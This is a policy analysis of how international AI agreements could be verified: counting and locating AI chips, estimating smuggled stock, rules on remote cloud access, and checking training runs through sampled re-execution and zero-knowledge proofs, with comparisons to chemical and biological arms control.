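### Which claims resemble chemistry and which biology

The next table applies the factors that separated the chemical and biological cases to the six AI claims.

| Claim | Number of sites | Visible infrastructure | Distinguishability | Integration (what a check may reveal) | Amount that matters | Closer to |
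|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A few large ones, many small ones | Buildings, cooling, power supply | Not needed for a count | Where the chips are and how many | Thousands of chips | Chemistry |
| Size | The large sites, unless the developer splits up the run | The same, in use for months | Not needed for a total | Little beyond the total | 10²⁶ operations in this example, but falling | Chemistry |
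| Data and code | Large sites for full training, far more for small changes | Only the chips | Better for weapons data than for general data | A company's most valuable secrets | Often under 1 percent of the original compute | In between |
| Model | Every site that runs it | Only the chips | Good for telling models apart, poor for telling their purpose | Little, if the check compares only fingerprints | One copied file | In between |
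| Use | Anywhere with a connection | None | Very poor | What users ask, including soldiers and patients | Sometimes a few answers | Biology |
| Nothing elsewhere | The whole country, and chips rented abroad | Clear at large sites, faint at small ones | Poor at small sites | Potentially anything, since the search has no boundary | Less each year | Chemistry for large sites, biology for small ones |

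The claim about where chips are located is the most similar to a declaration of a chemical plant. An inspector can check it by counting the chips, without learning what they compute or having to determine their purpose.

The size claim resembles the ink plant's accounts, but counts operations instead of tonnes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's compute to the US government twice a year. They would multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed actually used, and the number of seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, would together do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second when running at 40 percent of peak speed. They would need 289 days to reach the table's limit of 10²⁶ operations. If the owner accounts for only 200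 days of work, an inspector can ask about the rest, as an OPCW inspector asks about five missing tonnes.

The claim about use most resembles the case of a biology laboratory, where the same work can serve either purpose. Harack and colleagues point out that a request to find security holes in software may come from someone protecting it or someone attacking it. Wan, Tefera and colleagues note in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026) that armed forces can re-task a model built for logistics to choose targets. They worry that military AI will end up governed the way biological weapons are under the BWC, with signed treaties, voluntary reports and no verification.

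The claims about models and about data fall between the chemical and biological cases. Someone can copy a model's weights as easily as a bacterial culture, and one copy is enough. But bacteria multiply in cheap broth, whereas serving a copied model to millions of people takes chips that inspectors can count. Mass use of a forbidden model is therefore fairly similar to the chemical case, while a single specialised use is much closer to the biological one. The data-and-code claim has a similar split. A developer needs a large site to train a leading model from scratch, but fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The 10,000 chips above could fine-tune a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in under three days.

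A state's claim that it has no hidden chips gets harder to verify as the number of chips that matters shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of enforcing an AI agreement into controlling the chips that inspectors already monitor, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that, as this threshold falls, finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become impossible. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to search.

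### Compute thresholds and chemical schedules

Governments use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the 10,000 chips would cross in 29 days. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that this proxy has worked reasonably well because models have improved predictably with more training compute, a few manufacturers supply the chips, and outsiders can measure compute, detect it and deny it to others.

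A chemical schedule lists specific substances, such as sarin, which is as deadly now as it was in 1997, while a compute threshold specifies only an amount of computation. It is closer to the CWC's 200-tonne threshold for unscheduled organic chemicals, which helps inspectors find plants whose equipment could make more dangerous chemicals. Neither producing 200 tonnes of an ordinary solvent nor carrying out a large training run proves a military purpose.

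The CWC's schedules need updating when chemists invent something new. The listing of the Novichok agents took effect more than two years after the Salisbury poisoning, but the other entries remained as useful as before. A compute threshold goes out of date even if nobody invents a new kind of AI, because better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year (an assumption for illustration), 1,250 chips could do in three years' time what takes 10,000 today. An unrevised threshold would then miss models it was meant to cover, while lowering it would require inspectors to watch far more sites.

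Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled model with 8 billion weights scored 86 percent on a mathematics test, while a model with 235 billion weights, trained with nearly 60,000 times more compute, scored 85.7 percent. That ratio almost certainly leaves out most of the compute behind the small model, which started as an existing Qwen model and learned from a much larger DeepSeek one. A treaty that counted only the last training step would miss the same compute, so the size claim should include the compute used to train the models that a model was built on or learned from. This would not help much if a state distilled from a foreign model that anyone can download.

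A model can also give better answers by using more compute on each question (inference compute), for instance by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls this kind of substitution for training compute the dominant way of producing capability at the frontier. A limit on training compute doesn't restrict it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported ratio of one unit of training compute to four of inference, and suggests judging capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of the training compute would get the same score if it used ten times as much inference compute. The formula is easy to apply to a test but harder to write into a treaty, because users can choose a new amount of inference compute for every question, whereas training compute is fixed once the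 run ends. *Beyond Training* adds that a threshold for inference would also become outdated as algorithms improve.

Negotiators could partly solve this by following the general purpose criterion. They could ban the military uses they fear at any scale, and use compute thresholds only to decide what states must declare. A state that trained a small model to choose targets would then break its promise even if it didn't have to declare the model, just as Novichok was illegal before it was added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Negotiators would still have to revise the thresholds regularly. Baker and colleagues don't think any fixed amount of compute can stay under control indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will later be cheap.

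### What the Oxford Martin study finds verifiable

Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sort possible agreements into five families by what it would take to verify them. States could transfer knowledge, such as research on AI risks; transfer resources, such as chips; pool resources in a joint project; prepare together for AI emergencies; or regulate one another's development and use of AI. Harack and colleagues assume difficult conditions, in which developers can split a training run among many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work.

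It still finds that states could verify pooled projects and transfers today without new hardware. They could verify a pooled project because members of a joint institution can usually see what it does with their money and chips, and a transfer if the sender can tolerate the risk that the receiver will misuse what it gets.

Rules on computing in data centres, which include most of the claims above, are not verifiable today, but the study's forecast is that they will be after five years of serious effort. A crash programme might cover a few important data centres in about a year. Joint systems for detecting and responding to emergencies are rated "maybe" after five years. Rules on AI-enabled weapons are rated "very limited" now and "limited" later, largely because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. The study's ratings are based on judgement rather than trials.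 They also cover broad categories, and according to the study, rules on how people use AI are generally harder to verify than rules on how developers build it.

### Checking only the totals

Since detailed checks aren't ready, states could begin by verifying only totals, such as how many chips a country has, how much compute goes into training and how much each large customer uses. Harack and colleagues describe methods for estimating such totals as available and "relatively mature". Totals also reveal much less than training data or users' requests, so governments are more likely to accept the checks. The main practical difficulty is that a customer can spread its work across several cloud companies, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that the companies share information.

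For some promises, compute totals may be nearly enough to check compliance. On 28 July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If two governments agreed not to train models above a certain size, they would mostly need to know how much compute each had and how much of it went into training, and neither would have to read the other's data.

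In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) argues that compute totals reveal too little. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, lists rules that the United States and China might want. Developers would keep their models' written reasoning readable, report every model during and after training, and get approval before using one, even internally. Nobody could use AI for purposes on an agreed blacklist, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. A government could break any of these rules without changing its total training compute or how it divides compute between training and inference. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass (each time data goes through a model), and asks readers whether this is "trying too much".

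Cankaya is right that computation totals can't verify a promise of civilian use. Two data centres could each use 10²⁴ operations for inference, one to read hospital scans and the other to pick out targets. Even a record of every forward pass might not show whether the use was civilian, since Cankaya considers an approved model doing forbidden work the hardest violation to detect. States could still start with a promise about total computation, which they could check fairly soon, as long as they don't present it as proof of civilian use.

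### Leaving defence out

Governments may refuse any check on their military AI, at least at first. Harack and colleagues suggest letting each state exempt a few sites or workloads and tightening the limit over time. The size of the exemption would give other states a rough indication of how much compute goes to the military.

The value of the rest of the promise depends on whether the exemption has a limit. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and exempts 5 percent of them. If inspectors can account for the other 95 percent, and nothing is hidden elsewhere, they can establish that the armed forces are not borrowing civilian data centres and that the military programme has at most 50,000 chips. This is useful to a rival, but at the speed assumed earlier, 50,000 chips could still complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in 58 days. The treaty would do better to cap exempt compute at an absolute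 amount, because a percentage cap lets military compute grow with the country's total.

An unlimited exemption also undermines the negative claim, because when a satellite finds an undeclared data centre, the government can say it is military. Visitors to Russian biological sites in the 1990s had a similar problem with the military laboratories. States would at least need to declare how many chips they had exempted, even if they kept the locations secret. Harack and colleagues sketch one way to do this, which they call highly speculative. Both sides would inspect the chips inside a shipping container and seal it. The owner would then move it to a secret place while monitoring equipment kept sending signals. If both governments thought training mattered more than inference, they could allow only inference in the containers and keep all major training at known sites.

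Civilian work can also end up in the exempt defence sector. A company could train a model at an inspected site and then give the weights to the army, and its declarations about location, size and data would all still be true. An agreement could forbid such transfers, but enforcing the ban would require controlling every copy of the weights, and it wouldn't stop an army from using models that anyone can download. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI is often enough for narrow military jobs, so an army may not need a large model. With defence left out, inspectors could at most confirm that the declared civilian data centres are doing civilian work.

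## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

A country's rivals need to know roughly how many AI chips it has in total, whatever it exempts from inspection. The fewer hidden chips it would take to break the agreement, the more accurate that estimate has to be.

### How few hidden chips would matter

The calculation behind the size claim can be written as a formula:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

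The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example do about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, at a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40 percent utilisation (the share of peak speed reached in practice).

Newer chips are faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. Together, those TPUs had the computing power of 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s each. Ten thousand of them would do 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days and would reach 10²⁶, the limit in the imaginary promise, in 116 days, compared with 289 days for 10,000 H100s.

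Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100.

The table shows how many chips a government would have to hide to finish a training run in one year, according to the formula and again at 40 percent utilisation. The last column assumes that China had 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is roughly what Epoch AI's estimates imply.

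| Secret training run | H100s needed | TPUs needed | Share of China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 790 | 320 | 0.04% |
| 10²⁶ operations | 7,900 | 3,200 | 0.4% |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79,000 | 32,000 | 4% |

An error of less than half a percent in China's inventory could conceal enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Even an inventory that was 99 percent complete would leave out 19,000 chips, which could finish the run in five months, and 4,000 H100s could do it in two years.

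### Building the inventory

The first step is a baseline declaration, in which each state lists its chips by type, serial number, owner and location on a given date. Serial numbers let inspectors check whether a particular chip is still in the rack where it was listed. Inspectors can't do this with a chemical such as thiodiglycol, because one litre is the same as another.

Other governments then compare the list with records of production and sales. The manufacturer records how many chips it made, the designer how many it sold, and the server maker how many it installed. Suppose a designer sells 100,000 chips to server makers, who deliver machines containing 97,000. The other 3,000 may be faulty, in a warehouse or stolen, and someone has to explain which. As with the ink plant's accounts, a forger would have to make many companies' records agree, and some of those companies would be abroad.

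According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as how each country records goods passing through a port, so the gap justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 (an assumption for illustration), the $3.2 billion difference would cover 80,000 chips, ten times what the 10²⁶ run needs.

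Honest analysts make large mistakes too. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish its sales by type of chip, so Epoch AI infers them from the company's revenue, prices and comments to investors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted the cloud company Oracle's chips twice, because it hadn't subtracted them from a catch-all category of other owners. The error had inflated its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. Inspectors with access to serial numbers should be able to count chips much more accurately.

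Inspectors would next go to the data centres and count the chips. *Summary*, a 2026 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests an arrangement like the START nuclear treaty, under which inspectors would also examine chips for tampering. MIRI thinks this could begin almost immediately with current technology. Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips. If 7,900 of 1.9 million listed chips were missing, checking about 720 serial numbers would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The host would have to produce the selected chips quickly, before anyone could bring substitutes from elsewhere.

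Between visits, cameras at the exits could film any equipment that leaves, and numbered seals would show whether anyone had opened the racks. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the main purpose of such monitoring is to make sure that declared chips stay in their data centres. The cameras would not need to show what the chips were computing.

Some chips will leave a site for legitimate reasons, such as sale or scrapping. When an owner sells chips, both the old site and the new one should report the transfer so that inspectors can compare the two reports. Scrapping is riskier because there is no second site to confirm where the chips went. If 2 percent of 1.9 million chips failed each year (another assumption), owners would discard 38,000 a year, almost five times the number needed for the secret run. Inspectors would have to watch the destruction,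 or at least receive the broken chips and check their serial numbers. Otherwise a government could report working chips as scrap and move them to a hidden site.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so engineers have proposed that chips report their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and this signal has to go there and back, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away.

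Suppose the server is in Singapore, where the chip is meant to be. Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't there. Someone who tampers with the connection can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A slow reply proves very little, because the network may be busy.

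A fast reply proves only that something with the chip's key is nearby. If a smuggler extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could reply while the chip ran in Shenzhen. MIRI says chip makers did not design today's protections to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. A location check might therefore catch a dealer who resells servers but fail against a government. Protecting the key better is an engineering problem that chip makers could work on now, though it would mostly help with future chips.

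In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the available methods and recommends these timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It finds the cost feasible but "non-trivial". CSET expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to its shortcomings. It also wants a certified third party to run the servers, and a single body to know where each chip should be, even after it changes hands several times. Rival states would need something similar, since neither would trust a system that the other ran.

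By mid-November 2026, US law did not yet require any of this. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make exporters equip advanced chips with a way to detect diversion, and Congress was considering it for the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

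The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose timed replies or settle for periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company could remove incriminating equipment before an audit it knew was coming. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. The OPCW chooses many of its inspection sites at random and gives only a few days' notice for the same reason.

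The bill covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would help the US government find chips in Malaysia but give the Chinese government no information about chips in Texas. A treaty between the US and China would need checks in both directions.

### How complete China's list could be

Legal imports are the easiest part of a Chinese baseline to check. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, began considering case by case whether to allow sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the policy could allow exports of up to one million chips. Each sale would need a licence, so American officials would have a record to compare with China's declaration.

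Smuggled chips leave a much poorer record. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though sellers may exaggerate and two may advertise the same goods. Epoch AI later gathered evidence from indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025. That was about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, so the legal and domestic stock was about 1.2 million.

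Much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 smuggled chips, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the ends of that range to the 1.2 million gives China a total of about 1.5 to 2.8 million. If China declared 1.6 million, American analysts could not tell from these estimates whether the list was complete or more than a million short. The uncertainty is more than a hundred times the 7,900 chips that matter.

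China's own government could do much better, because it can order companies to register their chips. Owners might still hide smuggled chips if they feared a declaration would expose their suppliers to prosecution. An agreement could reduce that fear by barring the use of the baseline as evidence of past smuggling. Washington would dislike this concession, but each honest declaration would reduce the number of unknown chips.

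Chips made in China are a different problem because no foreign seller has a record of them. Huawei's Ascend chips probably account for about a quarter of the computing power that China is acquiring in 2026, or very roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. Outside estimates could easily be off by half, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese factories can probably make plenty of processors but don't have enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that a finished AI chip needs. Inspectors might therefore get a better upper limit on output by counting memory than by counting processors. They would have to keep revising that limit, since China's memory production will probably grow substantially over the next two years.

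### Searching for undeclared sites

When chips disappear from the records, inspectors have to look for the buildings that house them. An H100 uses very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. A secret site with 79,000 of them would need about 110 megawatts, and its power lines, transformers and cooling equipment would be hard to hide from a satellite. A site with 7,900 would need about 11 megawatts, which an existing factory might already use. The factory's owner could put the chips in one of its halls and still present the site as a factory.

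Electricity records might expose a supposed factory that uses power all night but ships few goods. But foreign inspectors would need the host government's permission to see them, and a government hiding a data centre could alter them. Records held abroad are harder for that government to fake. UN inspectors learned about Iraq's growth medium from the companies that had sold it, and makers of servers, cooling units and network equipment could provide similar evidence about a data centre. Suppliers' records are less useful when a country makes all this equipment itself.

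*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. It also considers whistleblowers and staff interviews highly promising, because they can reveal almost any kind of violation. A data centre needs electricians, technicians and engineers, and some of them may guess what it is for. But a training run may end before any of them talks. If the yearly risk of an insider talking were 5 percent, as assumed earlier for a germ weapons programme, a year-long run would have a 95 percent chance of finishing first.

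Satellites, power records and informants are most useful in combination. A satellite picture of new cooling units on a warehouse is weak evidence of an undeclared data centre, but it is much stronger if the owner also bought network equipment and an informant mentions AI. Inspectors would then need a right to enter, like the one in Article IX of the chemical treaty. No instrument can rule out a hidden group of a few thousand chips in a large country.

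### Knowing who uses a data centre

Even a perfect inventory of chips would not show who is using them, because the user may be in another country. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. A Chinese company could rent some of these in Malaysia without any chip failing a location check.

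For years this was legal under American export controls. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

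The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, close to the 790 that could complete a 10²⁵-operation run in a year.

To apply the rule, a supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls for "robust due diligence" on them, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. A customer registered in Singapore may belong to a holding company elsewhere, and the data centre may never have needed to ask who owns the customer. If its customers change after the chips arrive, the data centre itself may need a licence. A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies has 90 days to get one.

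The rule only partly deals with customers who spread their work across several cloud companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers" that work as a unit. Suppose a company rents 750 H100s from each of eleven unrelated operators. Together, the chips can perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, but each operator sees an order below the limit. If the customer connected the sites, they might well count as linked, but the operators might not know they were connected.

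The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that social media companies' recommendation systems qualify too. A Chinese company's declared purpose can therefore decide whether it needs a licence to use the chips. The same chips can train a chatbot, so somebody has to check what the customer is actually running.

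The United States already controls the sale of AI chips, but it has still found it necessary to make companies responsible for knowing about their customers, and it has only just begun to do so. A treaty could require cloud companies to verify who owns their customers and report the largest customers to an inspectorate, which could add up orders placed with different companies. This could be done with ordinary business records, at least for customers who don't use front companies.

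### How far chips resemble chemicals

The comparison with declared chemical plants works best for large data centres. They are expensive and stay in one place, and their suppliers and customers keep records that inspectors can compare. In some ways chips are easier to monitor than chemicals, because each has its own serial number and no one can make an advanced one in a small workshop.

AI chips are also harder to monitor than chemicals because they last for years and are easy to resell. The ink plant uses up its thiodiglycol, and inspectors can close that year's account once the ink is sold. A chip that went missing in 2024 can still be used to train a model in 2027. The chemical treaty also had to deal with weapons made before it began, but governments held most of them. Private companies and traders own many of the world's AI chips, and some may not know where the chips they sold have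 gone.

This problem partly shrinks with time, as the missing chips become a smaller share of all computing power. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Its central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is a third of what Broadcom shipped in TPUs in one quarter of 2026. If governments care mainly about which of them has more computing power, the old missing chips will soon matter much less. But if they want to prevent any secret run above a fixed size, 7,900 old H100s remain a danger until they break.

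Data centres can also share work over a network connection, whereas a government that split the production of nerve agent among eight workshops would have to move dangerous liquids between them, and each trip could attract attention. Eight data centres with 999 H100s each would all fall below a reporting threshold of 1,000 chips, but together they could do 10²⁶ operations in a year if the connection was fast enough to keep utilisation at 40 percent. Lowering the threshold to 100 would force the government to spread the same chips over about 80 sites, making the training slower and harder to keep secret. It would also put many universities, hospitals and small companies on the list, and inspectors would have to visit some of them.

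## Checking what a training run did

Inspectors can count a country's chips without knowing what those chips compute. To check a claim about data and code, such as a promise to keep weapons data below 1 percent, they need evidence about the training itself. Repeating the whole run to see whether it produces the same weights would cost as much as the original and require the developer to hand over its data and code, and even an honest repeat would end with slightly different weights. Most proposals therefore repeat only small, randomly chosen pieces of the run, at a site that protects the developer's secrets.

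### The basic scheme

A large training run may take a million steps. In each one, the chips use a batch of data to calculate a gradient, which determines how to adjust every weight. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep a training transcript of each run: the code and settings, the data in the order of use, and copies of the weights saved along the way. (Chinchilla is a language model.)

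Before training starts, the developer commits to the code, the settings and the order of the data by handing over their fingerprints. It also generates the starting weights with an agreed random-number program, so that it can't start from a finished model and pretend to have trained it. During the run, it commits to each saved copy of the weights.

Afterwards, the verifier picks segments at random, each running from one saved copy of the weights to the next. The developer takes the files for those segments to a small data centre that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. A program there checks that the files match the fingerprints. It then loads the first copy, trains it on the listed data and compares the result with the second copy. Only the verdict leaves the building. The same program can search the data for anything the agreement forbids. *Mechanisms to Verify International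 Agreements About AI Development* calls such shared computing infrastructure "a tall order", because every party has to be confident that it won't leak what they bring.

The early commitments make forgery harder. A developer with a finished model can invent a training history for it, for example by doctoring harmless-looking data until each step pushes the weights toward those of the finished model. If the developer has to commit to the data before the model exists, it can't know which weights to aim for.

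Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. They found that a language model briefly memorises the text it has just trained on, then gradually forgets it. If the developer says it used a certain batch just before saving the fiftieth copy of the model, that copy should be unusually good at predicting the batch. In experiments on models with up to a billion weights, their checks added as little as 1.3 percent to the compute of the original run. The test can show that the developer used the declared data, but it is much weaker at showing that the developer used no other data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the test could not reliably detect added data. The verifier also had to see the developer's data and weights, a problem Choi and colleagues left for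 later work.

### How many records to check

If a share *f* of the records in a transcript is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the false ones is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 0.1 percent of the records false, the chance that 3,000 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

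The number of records the verifier must check depends heavily on how much the developer falsifies, but barely on the length of the run. If each record covers one step and the run has a million steps, the verifier repeats 0.3 percent of the work. Repeating that share of a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100 H100s about three months at the speed assumed earlier. The last column below assumes that the model trained on ten trillion words, spread evenly over the records.

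| False records | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 trillion words |
| 1% | 299 | 100 billion words |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 billion words |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 billion words |

If a developer needed to hide only a billion words, 3,000 checks would have a 26 percent chance of catching it. If only one of a million steps were false, the verifier would have to repeat 950,000 steps to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

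The formula assumes that the developer can't predict which records the verifier will choose. That is hard to guarantee if the developer also needs to save storage. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that one copy of the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, takes up about 810 gigabytes. A million copies would take up 810,000 terabytes. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, suggest drawing segments during the run, soon after the developer commits to them, so that it can delete the rest. But if the developer knows there will be only ten draws, it can safely fake everything after the tenth. They therefore propose giving every segment the same independent chance of being checked, so that the developer never knows whether more checks will come.

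The records also have to be complete and fit together. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their protocol, as described, would let someone commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. The verifier can prevent this by checking that each segment starts with the weights the previous one ended with and that the last segment ends with the submitted model, which only requires comparing fingerprints.

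Finally, the formula assumes that the verifier will recognise any false record it draws. The verifier may fail to do so, because even honest re-runs don't match exactly.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits than this, but they split long sums among many small processors. Different kinds of chip combine the partial sums in different orders, and even a single chip may change the order from one run to the next. The small differences carry over into the next training step and can grow.

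One solution is to allow a tolerance. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same training on ten GPUs (the processors most AI developers use), measured how far the gradients differed, and treated any larger difference as cheating. Its method wrongly rejected at most 1.1 percent of honest work.

A tolerance also leaves room for cheating. Nguyen and colleagues measured errors on a scale where 1 meant that the developer had done none of the claimed training in a segment. For one type of image model, honest re-runs varied so much that the limit reached 0.84 in some cases. One segment in which the last 15 of 50 steps were fake had an error of 0.58 and passed, because the limit for that model was 0.65.

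The alternative is to make the chips add in a fixed order, so that a re-run matches the original to the last digit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. Exact re-runs can be harder for larger models, because with one common way of splitting a model among chips, today's settings for exact repetition cut the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 percent.

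Even if a run could be repeated exactly, a mismatch would not always prove cheating, because chips occasionally compute a wrong number without anyone noticing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which means 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of ten million chip-hours. If that run had a million steps and each error spoiled one, up to 0.1 percent of an honest developer's records would be wrong. By the formula, 3,000 checks would then have up to a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch in those records. States would have to accept a few mismatches or find a way to distinguish chip errors from cheating. That is still an open problem, and a clever cheat might disguise its changes as chip errors.

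### What researchers have tested

Nguyen and colleagues tested the sampling formula on small models with at most 500,000 weights. They faked part of some runs, then re-ran ten segments of each to check them. When 10 percent of a run was fake, the formula predicted that 35 percent of such runs would pass, and 31 to 47 percent did, depending on the type of model. When half was fake, none passed. They wrongly rejected 4.4 percent of honest runs for the image model and none for the other two types. They also looked for fakes using only the statistics that the developer reported about its training. This method could barely distinguish an honest developer from a cheat who copied those statistics from genuine training, so detection depended almost entirely on re-running segments. Re-running them took under 1.5 seconds per run, but the whole procedure took more computation than retraining because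 the verifier also trained its own model for comparison.

Liu and Sharma worked with much larger language models, from 100 million to 2 billion weights. Their system takes a fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays about 1 percent of the steps during training. This slowed training by at most 19 percent and increased memory use by at most 11 percent. The system almost always detected when enough data had been added, removed or substituted to corrupt a model. But by the same formula, a cheat who falsified only ten steps would have about a 10 percent chance of having one replayed.

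The fast version of Liu and Sharma's system relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and it assumes the developer can't copy or alter that program. That may be good enough for a public leaderboard of research models, the use they built it for, but a government with a capable intelligence service would probably break it.

*OVIG* is meant for companies that hire someone else to give an existing model further training. It added 14.3 percent to the computing required. Su and colleagues tried to cheat it by dropping some of the data, reusing old gradients, computing with fewer digits and altering the inputs, and the method caught every attempt. A more sophisticated attack, designed to stay within the method's tolerance, failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. However, rival states would have trouble using the method, because it needs a committee with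 an honest majority and does not keep data private during a dispute.

These results suggest that re-execution works with tolerable overhead. But Llama 3.1 is 200 times larger than the largest model in these tests, and none of the systems was tested against a state that could tamper with its own hardware. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution.

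### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could make the shared data centre unnecessary. The developer rewrites the computation as an enormous set of equations covering every multiplication and addition. It commits to all the numbers in them, and the verifier replies with random challenges. If any equation is false, the developer will almost certainly fail to answer the challenges consistently. If they all hold, the verifier could learn from the answers that the committed code, applied to the committed data, produced the committed weights, without seeing the code, data or weights.

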